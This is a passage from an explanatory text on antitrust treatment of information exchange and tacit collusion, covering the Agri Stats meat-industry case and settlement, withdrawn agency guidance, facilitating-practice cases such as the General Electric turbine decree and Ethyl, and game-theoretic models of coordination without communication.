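The safety zone's weakness was that it required data to be at least three months old in every market, whether petrol prices changed daily or contracts lasted a year. The Department of Justice withdrew the policy statements containing it in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's antitrust division, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make old data more valuable to competitors, and that an intermediary can make an exchange more harmful instead of less. In September 2023 the department sued Agri Stats, an intermediary that collects and shares data among meat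 processors.

### What Agri Stats sold

Agri Stats, founded in Indiana in 1985, collected data directly from the accounting systems of chicken, pork and turkey processors. It audited the data, converted them to common measures and sold them back to the processors in reports hundreds of pages long. The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), describes a "give-to-get" policy that required processors to supply complete data for all their plants. Grocery stores and restaurants asked to buy the reports but could not.

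The sales reports compared a processor's price for each product with the national average and with the average of the most expensive quarter of sellers. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains the proposed settlement to the public, adds that the reports showed how much more money the processor would make at either average price and how it ranked against competitors, for example fifth out of six. Some product categories had only two processors. Weekly reports used data 6 to 13 days old, and most monthly reports used data 30 to 60 days old. Other reports gave costs, output and profit margins for individual plants and companies.

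A processor near the bottom of the ranking knew that a customer who refused a price increase would struggle to find a cheaper supplier. Agri Stats's consultants also suggested products and customers to consider for increases, advice that an executive at Smithfield, a pork processor, summed up as "Just raise your price." Processors could use the output figures to decide whether to expand. According to the Federal Register text, the head of the chicken company Sanderson Farms told investors in 2009 that expanding made no sense because Agri Stats's information showed that nobody else was going to.

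Nearly every large processor took part. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Agri Stats' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for the federal government and the six states that sued with it, gives these shares:

| Market | Share held by Agri Stats's subscribers | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken processed | Over 95% | 2007–2021 |
| Pork slaughter capacity | At least 84% | 2012–2018 |
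| Turkey products | Over 80% | 2007–2018 |

### The evidence of harm

Agri Stats defended its reports as ordinary benchmarking that helps companies become more efficient. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation*, the company argued that the reports did not disclose actual prices or production volumes, and that the government had no empirical evidence that prices had risen or output had fallen across the market. Agri Stats' president, Eric Scholer, said the reports had helped chicken producers expand production and reduce costs (Farm Policy News, *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing*, 2026).

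The plaintiffs replied that they didn't need to prove a market-wide increase. Under *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), a plaintiff can show harm directly, for example through higher prices, or indirectly, through market power plus some evidence that the practice harms competition. Plaintiffs therefore have to prove less under the rule of reason than it might seem, though still much more than they would under a ban.

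The plaintiffs also had estimates of the effect on prices. Marc Rysman, a Boston University economist whom they hired, studied prices after Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports in 2019 in response to private lawsuits. After allowing for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 per cent. A separate bacon programme ran from 2011 to 2018, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats* (2026). Bacon prices rose by over 20 per cent after it began and fell by about 8.6 per cent after it ended.

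The chicken reports never stopped, so Rysman had to test them differently. If processors were competing, those with unusually high prices should have cut them about as often as those with unusually low prices raised theirs. Instead, processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the reports showed was low as to cut one the reports showed was high.

This is better evidence than most authorities have, but it has gaps. Processors facing lawsuits may have become more careful in all their dealings with rivals, so the missing reports alone may not explain the fall in pork and turkey prices. That caution is a weaker explanation for the bacon result, because prices moved in the expected direction both when the programme began and when it ended. In the chicken test, general inflation could also have made price increases more common than cuts. A trial would have examined these points.

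On 24 February 2026, Judge John Tunheim refused to decide the case for Agri Stats without a trial. MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026) reports that he found many open questions about whether Agri Stats's contracts had substantially harmed competition and consumers. He also let the expert witnesses on both sides testify. The ruling meant that the government's evidence was strong enough to be heard, but it did not decide whether the government was right.

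Private plaintiffs have also sued over the Agri Stats reports, with mixed results. In an earlier suit over chicken, a Chicago judge rejected the claim that Agri Stats had joined a price-fixing conspiracy, reasoning that providing a convenient way to pass on information was not enough, according to Pork Business' *Agri Stats Faces Justice Department Antitrust Lawsuit*. The judge did not decide whether the exchange was unlawful in itself, which was the government's claim. The turkey buyers did make that claim, under the rule of reason, but it failed in July 2026 against all five processors whose motions the court considered. In the same ruling, *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sent price-fixing claims against three of the five (Butterball, Jennie-O and Prestage) to trial, although a secret agreement is normally harder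 to prove than harm from exchanging data. The evidence included emails between competitors about cutting supply.

### The settlement

The government and the states settled with Agri Stats on 7 May 2026, days before the trial. Under the proposed judgment, Agri Stats could no longer sell sales reports or give processors other non-public price information. It could still report on production, costs and labour, but generally only as averages for the industry or for each quartile, without rankings or lists of participants. It would have to sell these reports to anyone in the United States who wants them. The judgment would last ten years, and a monitor would check compliance for up to seven.

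Apart from the ban on price data, some of the terms are looser than the safety zone the agencies had withdrawn as too lenient.

| | 1990s safety zone | Proposed Agri Stats judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-public prices | Allowed | Banned |
| Age of data | More than 3 months | At least 45 days on average; 90 days for production decisions |
| Contributors to a statistic | At least 5 | At least 3 |
| Largest contributor | 25% | 70% |
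| Access for buyers | Not required | Required for most reports |

The limits on contributors in the right-hand column apply to statistics that cover at least half of a segment's sales. Agri Stats's subsidiary, Express Markets, may also continue its own price reports, which are less detailed and buyers could already buy. Any new product category in these reports must include at least five processors, none with more than half of the sales.

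Giving buyers access to the data removes one of the harms the plaintiffs alleged, because a supermarket that can see industry costs will bargain better. But the processors can still watch one another, and the Norwegian grocers showed that even prices open to every customer can help rivals coordinate. The restrictions on the data's age and detail have to address that risk.

The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate concentration, called the settlement a slap on the wrist. In *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026), it objects that processors can still post sensitive information on their own websites and that Agri Stats's consultants can still advise several competitors at once. Its claim that Agri Stats may go on issuing sales reports is misleading, because the settlement allows them only under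 narrow exceptions, such as giving a company its own data. The payment is certainly small. Agri Stats will pay the states $350,000 in total, according to the settlement order published by the Minnesota Attorney General.

The Justice Department replies that the judgment achieves all or substantially all of what it could have won in court, without the time, cost and uncertainty of a trial. The turkey ruling two months later suggests that the uncertainty was real. But by settling, the government gave up the chance of a court decision, and firms need such decisions to know where the limits are when each exchange is judged by its effects. WilmerHale notes that this would have been the first federal antitrust enforcement trial in decades to focus on information exchange.

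As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the court had entered the final judgment. A notice published on 5 June opened 60 days of public comment, after which the judge must decide whether the settlement is in the public interest. Agri Stats must already follow the terms under an interim order the court entered on 18 May. *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes* (Vickers, 2026) covers the approval of a separate settlement with chicken consumers, in which Agri Stats promised to change its conduct but paid no cash.

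### Guidance withdrawn and not yet replaced

In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general collaboration guidelines of 2000. They explained that the guidelines relied on outdated methods and on policy statements the agencies had already withdrawn, and did not address technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing. They advised companies to consult the statutes and case law instead. The case law consists largely of the five decisions above and the arguments about them, so this advice gave a small trade association little help. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

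The inquiry accepted comments until 24 April, and on 1 July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the agencies were still revising the guidelines. Several experts on the Chamber's panel wanted the safety zone restored. One thought the agencies would not need fixed numbers of competitors or months if they explained their standards. The American Action Forum proposes a new zone in which the required delay depends on how often the underlying data change. This would fix the main fault of the three-month rule and resembles the European Commission's use of pricing cycles to decide when data are historical.

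Clearer guidance may not be enough when rivals coordinate for a purpose other than competition. In 2026 AI developers asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to slow development together, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Supporters of an exemption or a safe harbour argue that an agreement between rivals to delay new capabilities carries obvious legal risk whatever its motive, so developers may avoid even the discussions that safety requires. Opponents answer that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards, and that direct regulation is the better remedy if competition is pushing developers to take risks. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but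 saw value in guidance, such as letters in which the agencies assess a specific plan in advance. One doubted that courts could approve a slowdown under the rule of reason, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to let an industry justify a restriction on competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

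## The case for regulating more than communication

In *United States v. General Electric Company* (1962), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania barred American makers of steam turbines from exchanging price information. The government had recently exposed a cartel in electrical equipment. In May 1963, General Electric announced a new pricing policy to its customers, and Westinghouse, by then its only American rival in large turbines, adopted a very similar one. The Justice Department later alleged that these policies had helped the two companies coordinate for years without the secret meetings the cartel had used.

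The ban on exchange did little to prevent this because each company was addressing its customers. An effects test could have covered the companies' published prices, but not the promises in their sales contracts, which gave each company a reason not to cut prices. Some critics conclude that the law should punish coordinated high prices however firms reach them. Others would ban specific practices that make coordination easier, without regulating the prices themselves.

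### Can a court order a firm to ignore its rivals?

Donald Turner, a lawyer and economist who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in a 1962 article that interdependent pricing is not agreement. A wheat farmer looks at the market and chooses whatever earns the most. A firm with one large rival does the same, but it also has to consider the rival's likely reaction. Turner saw no reason to call the firm a conspirator if the farmer is a competitor. He called setting the most profitable price in light of all market facts "vitally necessary" to competitive markets (quoted in Kaplow 2011, *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing*).

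Turner also doubted that a court could do anything useful. Like Breyer after him, he saw no sense in ordering a firm to ignore its rivals. If two firms with costs of €4 a unit had silently settled on €10, as in the earlier example, such an order would not specify what price to charge instead. A court could order them to charge €4, but then, like the regulator of a water company, it would have to revisit the price whenever costs or quality changed. If the problem was too few sellers, Turner preferred to create more of them. In 1959, he and the economist Carl Kaysen had proposed a law that would have let courts break up firms with lasting market power, but Congress never passed such a law. *Solving the Oligopoly Problem*, a 1996 article on Turner's attempt, describes his approach as still influential.

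Richard Posner replied in 1969 that a small number of sellers does not by itself produce a high price. Each seller has to decide repeatedly not to undercut the others, and people weigh the consequences of such decisions. "Tacit collusion is not an unconscious state," Posner wrote in a later book. If damages cost a firm more than it earns from the high price, a rational manager will cut the price without a court having to specify by how much.

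Posner was more cautious in his judicial opinions. In a 2002 opinion in a case about corn syrup, he accepted that the words of Section 1 were broad enough to cover a purely tacit agreement, but noted a general belief that plaintiffs must prove actual communication. In 2015 he wrote the opinion that ended a suit against mobile networks over the price of text messages. Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, finds very different approaches to enforcement in the 1969 article and the 2015 opinion.

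### Punishing the outcome

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, took up Posner's early argument in the 2011 paper and in a book, *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013). He would have courts ask whether rivals have coordinated to raise prices, and by how much, without requiring proof of how they did it. A firm that expects its rivals to retaliate has the same incentive not to undercut them whether it learned to expect this by meeting with them or by watching the market, and buyers lose the same amount.

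Kaplow's most original objection to a rule based on communication is what he calls the paradox of proof. Suppose prices are suspiciously high in two markets, and there is no direct evidence of contact in either. One market has two sellers, a standard product and public prices, so the firms could probably coordinate without talking. The other has nine sellers with varied products, who would struggle to coordinate without meeting. A court looking for communication will more readily infer it in the market with nine sellers, and the two sellers can defend themselves by showing how easy silent coordination would be. But the two sellers are more likely to have coordinated successfully and to keep doing so. High prices in the market with nine sellers are also more likely to have an innocent cause, so the court risks punishing firms that were competing.

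The paradox depends on firms being able to coordinate without communicating in markets where coordination is easy. Kaplow admits that this is uncertain, since prosecuted cartels have held elaborate discussions even in very concentrated industries. If firms always had to communicate, a rule limited to communication would miss little coordination. Kaplow replies that proof of coordination would then also be proof of communication, so courts could skip asking whether firms had communicated.

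Kaplow recommends a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance that the authorities catch the coordination. In the earlier example, coordinating on €10 earns the two firms a combined €18,720 a year and costs buyers €28,080. If the authorities catch one such case in four, the fine for a year's coordination should be €112,320. The expected fine is then €28,080, more than the firms can gain, so they do better by competing. Kaplow adds that an injunction alone would not deter anyone, just as a thief would have little reason to stop if the only risk were an order not to steal again.

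This is a good answer to Turner's question about what a court would order, since the court only has to order payment. But managers still need to know what conduct will avoid the fine. In the simplest version of the example, if the rival charges €10 and a price of €9.90 would raise this week's profit, they can avoid the fine by charging €9.90. This guidance is less useful if the rival would match the cut within the hour, because the cut would then earn almost nothing, even in the short run. Pricing programs that learn to charge high prices raise a further problem, since there may be no manager whose reasons a court could examine.

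Courts would also struggle to tell how much of a high price is due to coordination. If the same two firms choose output instead of prices, they reach €8 without coordinating. A court that saw a price of €8 and a cost of €4 might conclude that the firms had coordinated part of the way to €10, and fine them for competing in their industry's ordinary way. Kaplow would look for other signs, such as sudden price wars or internal documents about rivals' reactions, and would impose smaller fines where the measured overcharge was small. Smaller fines make a mistake less harmful, but that doesn't help much here, because the apparent overcharge is the full €4.

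Critics also object that a monopolist may lawfully charge a high price, so a few large firms should be free to do the same. Kaplow points out that this reasoning would also legalise ordinary cartels. The more serious objection is that courts might punish firms that are in fact competing, and Kaplow agrees that this risk should be central. Its seriousness depends on how often firms coordinate without communicating and how reliably courts could recognise such coordination. Kaplow concedes that the evidence on both is incomplete.

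### Banning the practice instead

Facilitating practices are conduct that makes coordination easier to reach or maintain without being an agreement on price. The law on these practices is based on the idea that a court can order a firm to drop a clause from its contracts even if it can't tell the firm what to charge.

In *Opinion of the Commission*, FTC commissioner Michael Pertschuk (1983) argued that Section 5 of the FTC Act should not prohibit high parallel prices alone, because the agency would have to decide which prices were reasonable. But he saw no reason for antitrust law to protect a practice that supports such prices in a tight oligopoly and does nothing for competition. He quotes a 1978 treatise in which Turner and Phillip Areeda accepted a remedy aimed at such a practice, seeing "no serious practical or logical problems" in ordering individual oligopolists to stop quoting only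 delivered prices.

Salop (1982), in *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, showed how such practices can change which actions are profitable for a firm. Salop, an economist, had worked on the FTC's case against the fuel-additive makers Ethyl and Du Pont, and he used their names in an invented example where each firm chooses a high or a low price. In the right-hand column, a firm that undercuts its rival must also pay a penalty of 50 to an outsider.

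| Ethyl's price, Du Pont's price | Profits of Ethyl and Du Pont | Profits with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| High, low | −10, 140 | −10, 90 |
| Low, high | 140, −10 | 90, −10 |
| Low, low | 70, 70 | 70, 70 |

Undercutting would raise a firm's profit from 100 to 140, at least until its rival responded, but the penalty brings that profit down to 90. The penalty also makes it easier to raise prices. If both prices are low and Ethyl raises its own, Du Pont earns 90 by staying low and 100 by following. Real firms would be unwise to sign a contract that openly penalised price cuts, but several ordinary commercial practices can have similar effects.

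A firm that raises its price alone loses sales until its rivals follow. In Salop's example, its profit falls from 70 to −10. If it announces the increase 30 days ahead, it can withdraw it before losing any sales if its rivals don't announce the same increase. Such advance notices were at issue in *Airline Tariff Publishing*, a case about airline fares. But customers use notices to plan their purchases, and Posner pointed out that being able to restore a high price easily after a price war can also hurt the firms, because each then has less to fear from starting one.

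In a most-favoured-customer clause, the seller promises a buyer that no other customer will get a lower price. The seller can then no longer offer a secret discount to one large buyer, the kind of price cut that rivals find hardest to detect, though it can still cut its price to everyone. However, the clause makes it harder to punish a rival. If Du Pont quietly discounts to a few of Ethyl's customers, Ethyl's profit in the example falls from 100 to 80, but responding with a price cut for all its customers would reduce it to 60. Ethyl may therefore let the discounts continue.

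**Price protection.** Here the promise extends to past orders: if the seller later charges somebody less, earlier customers get a refund. Suppose a turbine maker earns a margin of $2 million on each machine and has four orders under protection. It could win a fifth by taking $500,000 off the price. The new order would bring in $1.5 million, but the refunds would cost $2 million. In general, with a margin of *g* and *m* protected orders, a discount of *c* pays only if

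g − c > mc, or c < g/(m + 1).

In this case, the protection clause reduces the largest discount worth offering from just under $2 million to just under $400,000. Small discounts are still profitable, so the clause weakens price competition without ending it.

Under uniform delivered pricing, every buyer pays the same price, freight included, regardless of distance. Rivals then have one price to match instead of a factory price and a table of freight rates, and no seller can hide a discount in the delivery charge.

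Buyers accept price-protection clauses because each one gains from its own protection, while the cost of weaker competition falls mostly on other buyers. Sellers don't have to agree with each other to use them. In a model by Thomas Cooper that Salop adapts, when only one firm offers price protection, its profit rises from 70 to 80 and its rival's rises from 70 to 130. A law that applies only to agreements between firms doesn't cover a firm that adopts such a clause for its own benefit.

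### The turbine decree

Turbines are difficult for rivals to coordinate on. Each is built to order, and manufacture usually took two to three years or more, according to *Ohio Valley Electric Corp. v. General Electric Co* (1965), a judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Manufacturers priced them using thick books that were both technical manuals and a way to compare different companies' machines.

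In 1963, General Electric made its prices much simpler for Westinghouse to match. It issued a new price book and announced a single multiplier that turned every book price into an actual price, so Westinghouse could match the price of any machine with a similar book and the same multiplier. General Electric also promised customers six months of price protection, which gave Westinghouse some assurance that General Electric would not offer secret discounts.

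The Justice Department challenged these arrangements in the 1970s, and both companies accepted changes to the 1962 order without a trial or admission of wrongdoing. *United States v. General Electric Co* (1977) contains General Electric's terms, and the Westinghouse decree of the same day is identical. Each of the main terms addressed a particular aid to coordination.

| Term for General Electric | What it made harder |
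|---|---|
| No price protection | Assuring a rival that discounts would be costly |
| No showing the price book to outsiders or quoting a price as a percentage of it | Matching the price of a custom machine with one number |
| A new price book based on the company's own costs | Continuing to use the old common scale |
| No publishing lists of outstanding bids for five years after they were made | Checking what a rival had offered |
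| No using or keeping Westinghouse's price books | Predicting a rival's bid |

This is the best practical answer to Turner's objection. General Electric only had to stop doing certain things, most of them for fifteen years. The court did not set a price or tell the company to ignore Westinghouse, and the decree expressly let it change a customer's price in response to competition. Even this took detailed supervision. General Electric had to number its price books, log who received them and keep its price calculations for five years. The secrecy also deprived electricity companies of a convenient way to compare prices. Because both companies consented, no court decided whether their policies had been illegal.

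### *Ethyl*

The FTC tried to get a ruling on that point in a case about lead antiknock compounds, which refiners added to petrol to stop engines knocking. Ethyl was the only American producer until Du Pont entered in 1948. PPG followed in 1961 and Nalco in 1964. By 1974 Du Pont had 38.4 per cent of the market, Ethyl 33.5, PPG 16.2 and Nalco 11.8. Because most new American cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol, sales of the compounds fell from more than a billion pounds in 1974 to about 400 million in 1980.

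In 1979 the FTC brought a complaint against all four producers over four practices that each company had adopted separately: advance notice of price changes to customers, announcements to the press, most-favoured-customer clauses and uniform delivered pricing. The FTC argued that these practices reduced each producer's uncertainty about the others and helped keep prices high. It did not allege any agreement, even a tacit one.

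The law on this was unsettled. In *Cement Institute* (1948), the Supreme Court remarked that an unfair method of competition need not involve a combination between firms. But in *Boise Cascade* (1980), an appeals court overturned an FTC order against plywood makers who charged for freight from the West Coast on wood from southern mills, because the FTC had not shown that the practice actually harmed competition.

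The FTC set itself a demanding test in *Ethyl*. It would condemn a practice only if the market was prone to coordination, there was substantial evidence of poor competition, and no benefit to competition offset the harm. In 1983 it ruled, by three votes to one, that the four producers had broken the law. It allowed press announcements and the 30 days' notice in the contracts, but objected to Ethyl and Du Pont's few extra days' notice and most-favoured-customer clauses, and to delivered pricing by all four. Its order applied only to Ethyl and Du Pont.

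The two companies appealed, and in *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C.* (1984) the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set the order aside. The judges thought the market was more competitive than the FTC had claimed. Nalco sold more than 80 per cent of its output below list price, and PPG more than a third. Ethyl and Du Pont rarely discounted, but they competed by offering free equipment and technical help. Twenty of the 24 increases in list prices followed announced increases in the price of lead. The extra notice also seemed to matter little, because customers phoned round for a better offer and producers usually learned of a rival's change within hours.

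The court's other reason was that the practices had innocent origins. Ethyl introduced them when it had no competitors. Delivered pricing answered customers' requests, and the most-favoured-customer clause assured small refiners that larger ones such as Texaco would not get a better deal. The court also asked when the practices were supposed to have become illegal. Between 1960 and 1974, the price of one of the two main compounds rose 17 per cent and that of the other fell 10 per cent, while prices in general rose 57 per cent.

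Slow price growth over the whole period is weak evidence of competition, because federal controls froze antiknock prices from August 1971 to January 1974. A clause that Ethyl adopted innocently as a monopolist could still have reduced competition once it had rivals. The two companies that avoided discounts had 72 per cent of the market and earned more than one and a half times the chemical industry's average return in every year the FTC studied. The court attributed this to a "natural oligopoly", with few sellers, a standard product and buyers who would not buy less if the price rose. The conditions that made coordination likely therefore helped to excuse the firms, which resembles Kaplow's paradox.

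The court's objection to the order's vagueness was stronger. A business could hardly have guessed that 30 days' notice was legal and a few days more was not, or that a clause was unfair in Du Pont's contracts but not in Nalco's. The court held that, without at least a tacit agreement, the FTC must show some sign of oppressiveness before it can call a practice in an oligopoly unfair, such as the lack of an independent legitimate business reason for the practice, or evidence that the producer had an anticompetitive purpose.

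Judge Lumbard agreed that the FTC had failed to prove a substantial effect on competition, but he would not have limited its powers as the majority did. He thought clear standards would be hard to write, but no harder than in other cases where courts weigh harms and benefits. He also noted that Section 5 leads only to orders about future conduct, not prison or triple damages, so a firm that guesses wrong has less to lose. His approach would have let the FTC try again with better evidence. Under the majority's approach, a firm can usually defend a practice by pointing to a customer who asked for it, regardless of its effect on prices.

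### Invitations to collude

A proposal to a rival to raise prices is easier to condemn under the *Ethyl* standard, because its purpose is plain and it seldom has a legitimate reason. If the rival refuses, there is no agreement, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply. In 1982 the head of American Airlines phoned the head of Braniff and proposed that both raise fares by 20 per cent. Braniff's chief recorded the call and gave the tape to the government. The Justice Department had to sue for attempted monopolization under Section 2. That claim worked only because the two airlines dominated the Dallas–Fort Worth airport.

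The turbine decree barred General Electric from publishing anything intended to convey, even indirectly, an invitation to agree on prices. This term lasted 25 years, longer than any other in the decree. Since the 1990s the FTC has used Section 5 against such invitations by other firms, without having to show that the rival accepted or that the two could dominate a market. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, one of two publishers of coupon inserts for American newspapers. The FTC alleged that Valassis had used a conference call with investment analysts to tell its rival on what terms it would end a price war. A ban on private exchange would miss public statements like these, but because the case settled, no court tested the FTC's theory.

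The FTC's general policy on Section 5 has changed twice since *Valassis*. In 2015 the agency said it would apply a test close to the rule of reason. The FTC (2021) rescinded that statement as an unjustified limit on its authority. In November 2022 it issued a broader statement, which lists invitations to collude and practices that facilitate tacit coordination among possible violations and does not require proof of actual harm in each case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) objects that the 2022 criteria are ambiguous and discourage legitimate competition, and proposes replacing them. The Chamber represents businesses that would face such cases, but its complaint about ambiguity is much like the court's in *Ethyl*.

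The 2022 statement appears to still be in place, with no reports of a withdrawal by early December 2026. However, it does not bind courts, so a company facing an FTC order over delivered pricing or advance notices could still rely on *Ethyl*.

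## Whether coordination requires communication in theory

The better rivals can coordinate without talking, the more Kühn's ban on communication would miss compared with Kaplow's penalty for coordinated prices. Game theorists have studied coordination without communication since the 1960s. In most of their models, firms have already settled on a high price, and the question is whether they can tell when one of them undercuts it.

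### Bad luck or a secret discount

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated collusion as a problem of information. A steelmaker that wants more business can offer a large customer a secret discount and deny it if a rival asks. The customer's word is unreliable, since buyers also invent offers to get a better price. Rivals therefore have to infer the discount mainly from the customers they lose, and they lose some customers every year for other reasons.

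*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting a cheating rival to a game of dice in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. With a fair die, the probability of losing at least 20 is about 8 per cent. The probability of losing at least 40 rounds out of 100 is about 2 per cent, so a player who keeps going will eventually know whether the die is loaded. A firm can watch its sales in the same way, but a cheating rival earns extra profit while the firm waits.

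Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one discount, a firm that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being found out, and with 1,000 customers discovery is almost certain. He therefore predicted that firms would give secret discounts to a few large buyers and charge small buyers the full collusive price. He also predicted that collusion would work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every bidder then sees what the others offered.

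Stigler also calculated how much rivals gain by pooling their records. In one case, ten firms share 100 customers, each of whom has a 90 per cent chance of returning to the same seller. A cheating firm can raise its sales by about 50 per cent, taking a little from each rival, before any single rival becomes suspicious. If the nine rivals combine their figures, the cheating firm can gain less than 30 per cent before they become suspicious. But Stigler noted that such pools have a weakness, because one of the members supplying figures may be the firm that is cutting prices.

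### Price wars without a cheat

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how firms can coordinate even if they never find out who cheated, as long as they all see the same evidence. In their model, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on total output and random demand. Firms cannot see each other's output, so when the price drops, they cannot tell whether demand was weak or a rival produced too much.

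The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger price. Then, for a fixed number of periods, they produce as much as they would without coordinating, before returning to the restricted output. A firm that secretly produces more earns more today but makes such a price war more likely. The scheme works if the extra risk just offsets the extra profit.

Let A be a firm's expected profit in a normal period, N its profit during a price war, d the discount factor as before, F the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period, and T − 1 the length of a war. The value of taking part is

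N/(1 − d) + (A − N) / (1 − d + (d − d^T)F).

The first term is what the firm would earn by competing forever. The second is the gain from coordinating, which shrinks if price wars are frequent or long.

In equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its own strategy, no firm cheats, and every firm knows this. Weak demand causes all the price wars. The firms still have to fight them, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

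Green and Porter give an example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks and a price war lasts ten weeks, so a war starts about once a year. Two output-setting firms in the earlier market would jointly earn €360 a week while coordinating on €10 and €320 while competing at €8. Following this pattern, they would spend a fifth of their time at war and earn €352 a week on average, and the average price would be €9.60. They would actually earn slightly less, since they also have to produce somewhat more than a monopolist in normal weeks to limit the temptation to cheat. Even so, buyers get back only a small part of what coordination costs them.

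Green and Porter argued that repeated price wars may keep collusion going, though authorities had often taken them as a sign that it was failing by itself. Green and Porter's figures are close to Porter's disputed estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s.

Green and Porter's model is weaker evidence for silent coordination than it may seem. They thought it natural to assume that firms would need an explicit agreement to arrive at a scheme this complicated. The scheme also requires evidence that all the firms can see, which in their example is weekly price data that a trade association sends its members. A ban covering those data could remove the signal the scheme depends on.

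### When each firm sees something different

Stigler's firms often have no signal that all of them observe. Suppose two firms sell slightly different products and one has a month of low sales. If it responds with a price war, its rival, whose sales were normal, won't know why and may take the price cuts for cheating. The first firm also has little reason to start the war. If the scheme is working, the rival has not cheated and, unaware of the low sales, isn't expecting a price war. But if the first firm never reacts to low sales, the rival can safely cheat.

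*Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori 2001) attributes the difficulty of these models to this lack of common information. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori 1998), firms create some common information by voluntarily telling each other what they have observed, so they can all act on the same record. Aoyagi (2005) notes that firms in such models report publicly and simultaneously. One way to keep the reports honest is to let a firm's report affect only how the others are treated, so that the firm gains nothing by lying.

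Matsushima and Kandori proved that, by communicating, sufficiently patient firms can sustain almost any profits, including a monopolist's. They acknowledged that they had not proved communication was necessary.

### How an unverifiable report can expose a price cut

*On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2014), a draft of work published in 2016, showed that exchanging sales reports can raise rivals' profits from modest to almost monopoly levels, even when the reports are cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to send and nobody can check them. Sales reports between rivals are often of this kind, and a firm willing to undercut its rival would presumably also lie about its sales.

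The model has two firms with slightly different products. Each firm sees its own sales but not its rival's price or sales. The logarithms of the two firms' sales follow a joint normal distribution. Prices affect both the average sales of each firm and the correlation between the two firms' sales. The correlation is high when prices are equal and falls as the price gap widens.

Two shops at opposite ends of a street show why this can happen. On some days customers don't mind walking, and on others they go to the nearer shop. If the shops charge the same price, they sell similar amounts on both kinds of day. If one is cheaper, it gets far more than half the customers when they don't mind walking, but only slightly more than half on other days, so it is harder to infer one shop's sales from the other's.

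The first part of the proof puts an upper limit on what firms can earn without communicating. It does this using a simple form of cheating, in which a firm cuts its price once and leaves it there. If sales are noisy enough, the rival will react too late or too seldom to make this unprofitable.

The earlier market with two slightly different products can illustrate the argument. Each firm earns €180 a week if both charge €10, and €160 if they compete and charge €8. A firm that cuts its price to €8.50 while its rival stays at €10 earns €202.50, and the rival's expected sales fall from 30 units to 22.5. Suppose that sales are so noisy that a week of cheating changes the probability of any given reaction by at most one percentage point. After t weeks the change is at most t points. With d = 0.9, the average over all future weeks, counting later weeks for less, is at most

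1% × d/(1 − d) = 9%.

The cheating firm therefore earns on average at least 91 per cent of €202.50, or about €184, even if it would earn nothing once the rival reacted. That is more than €180, so the firms cannot keep the price at €10 nearly all the time. This much noise would be realistic for a manufacturer whose chance of winning a large order in a given week falls from 4 to 3 per cent when a rival undercuts it, but unlikely for a supermarket.

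The second part of the proof adds communication. Both firms charge the monopoly price, report their sales truthfully at the end of each period, and stop cooperating if the reports don't match. In a simple version, each firm reports only whether its sales were above or below the median for a price of €10. If the firms' sales have a correlation of r, the chance that two honest reports disagree is arccos(r)/π. Suppose the correlation is 0.99 when prices are equal and falls steadily to 0.5 as one firm lowers its price to €8.50.

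| | Both charge €10 | One firm cuts to €8.50 |
|---|---|---|
| That firm's expected profit this week | €180 | €202.50 |
| Correlation of the two firms' sales | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the reports disagree | 4.5% | about 33% |

A firm that cheats by cutting its price can report whatever it likes, but its report has to match the rival's, which it hasn't seen. Before the price cut, it could predict the rival's report almost exactly from its own sales. After the cut, its sales are a poor predictor, and even its best guess is wrong about a third of the time. If the firms reported one after the other, the second could copy the first, and comparing the reports would be useless.

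If a disagreement sends both firms back to €8 for good, the prospect of continued coordination is worth €20/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.045), or about €142, to each firm. Cutting the price brings in €22.50 now but raises the chance of losing that prospect by about 29 percentage points, an expected loss of about €37. Both firms therefore keep to €10. False alarms end the arrangement after about 22 weeks on average, but because later profits count for less, each firm's average profit is still about €174. With a correlation of 0.999, it would be about €178.

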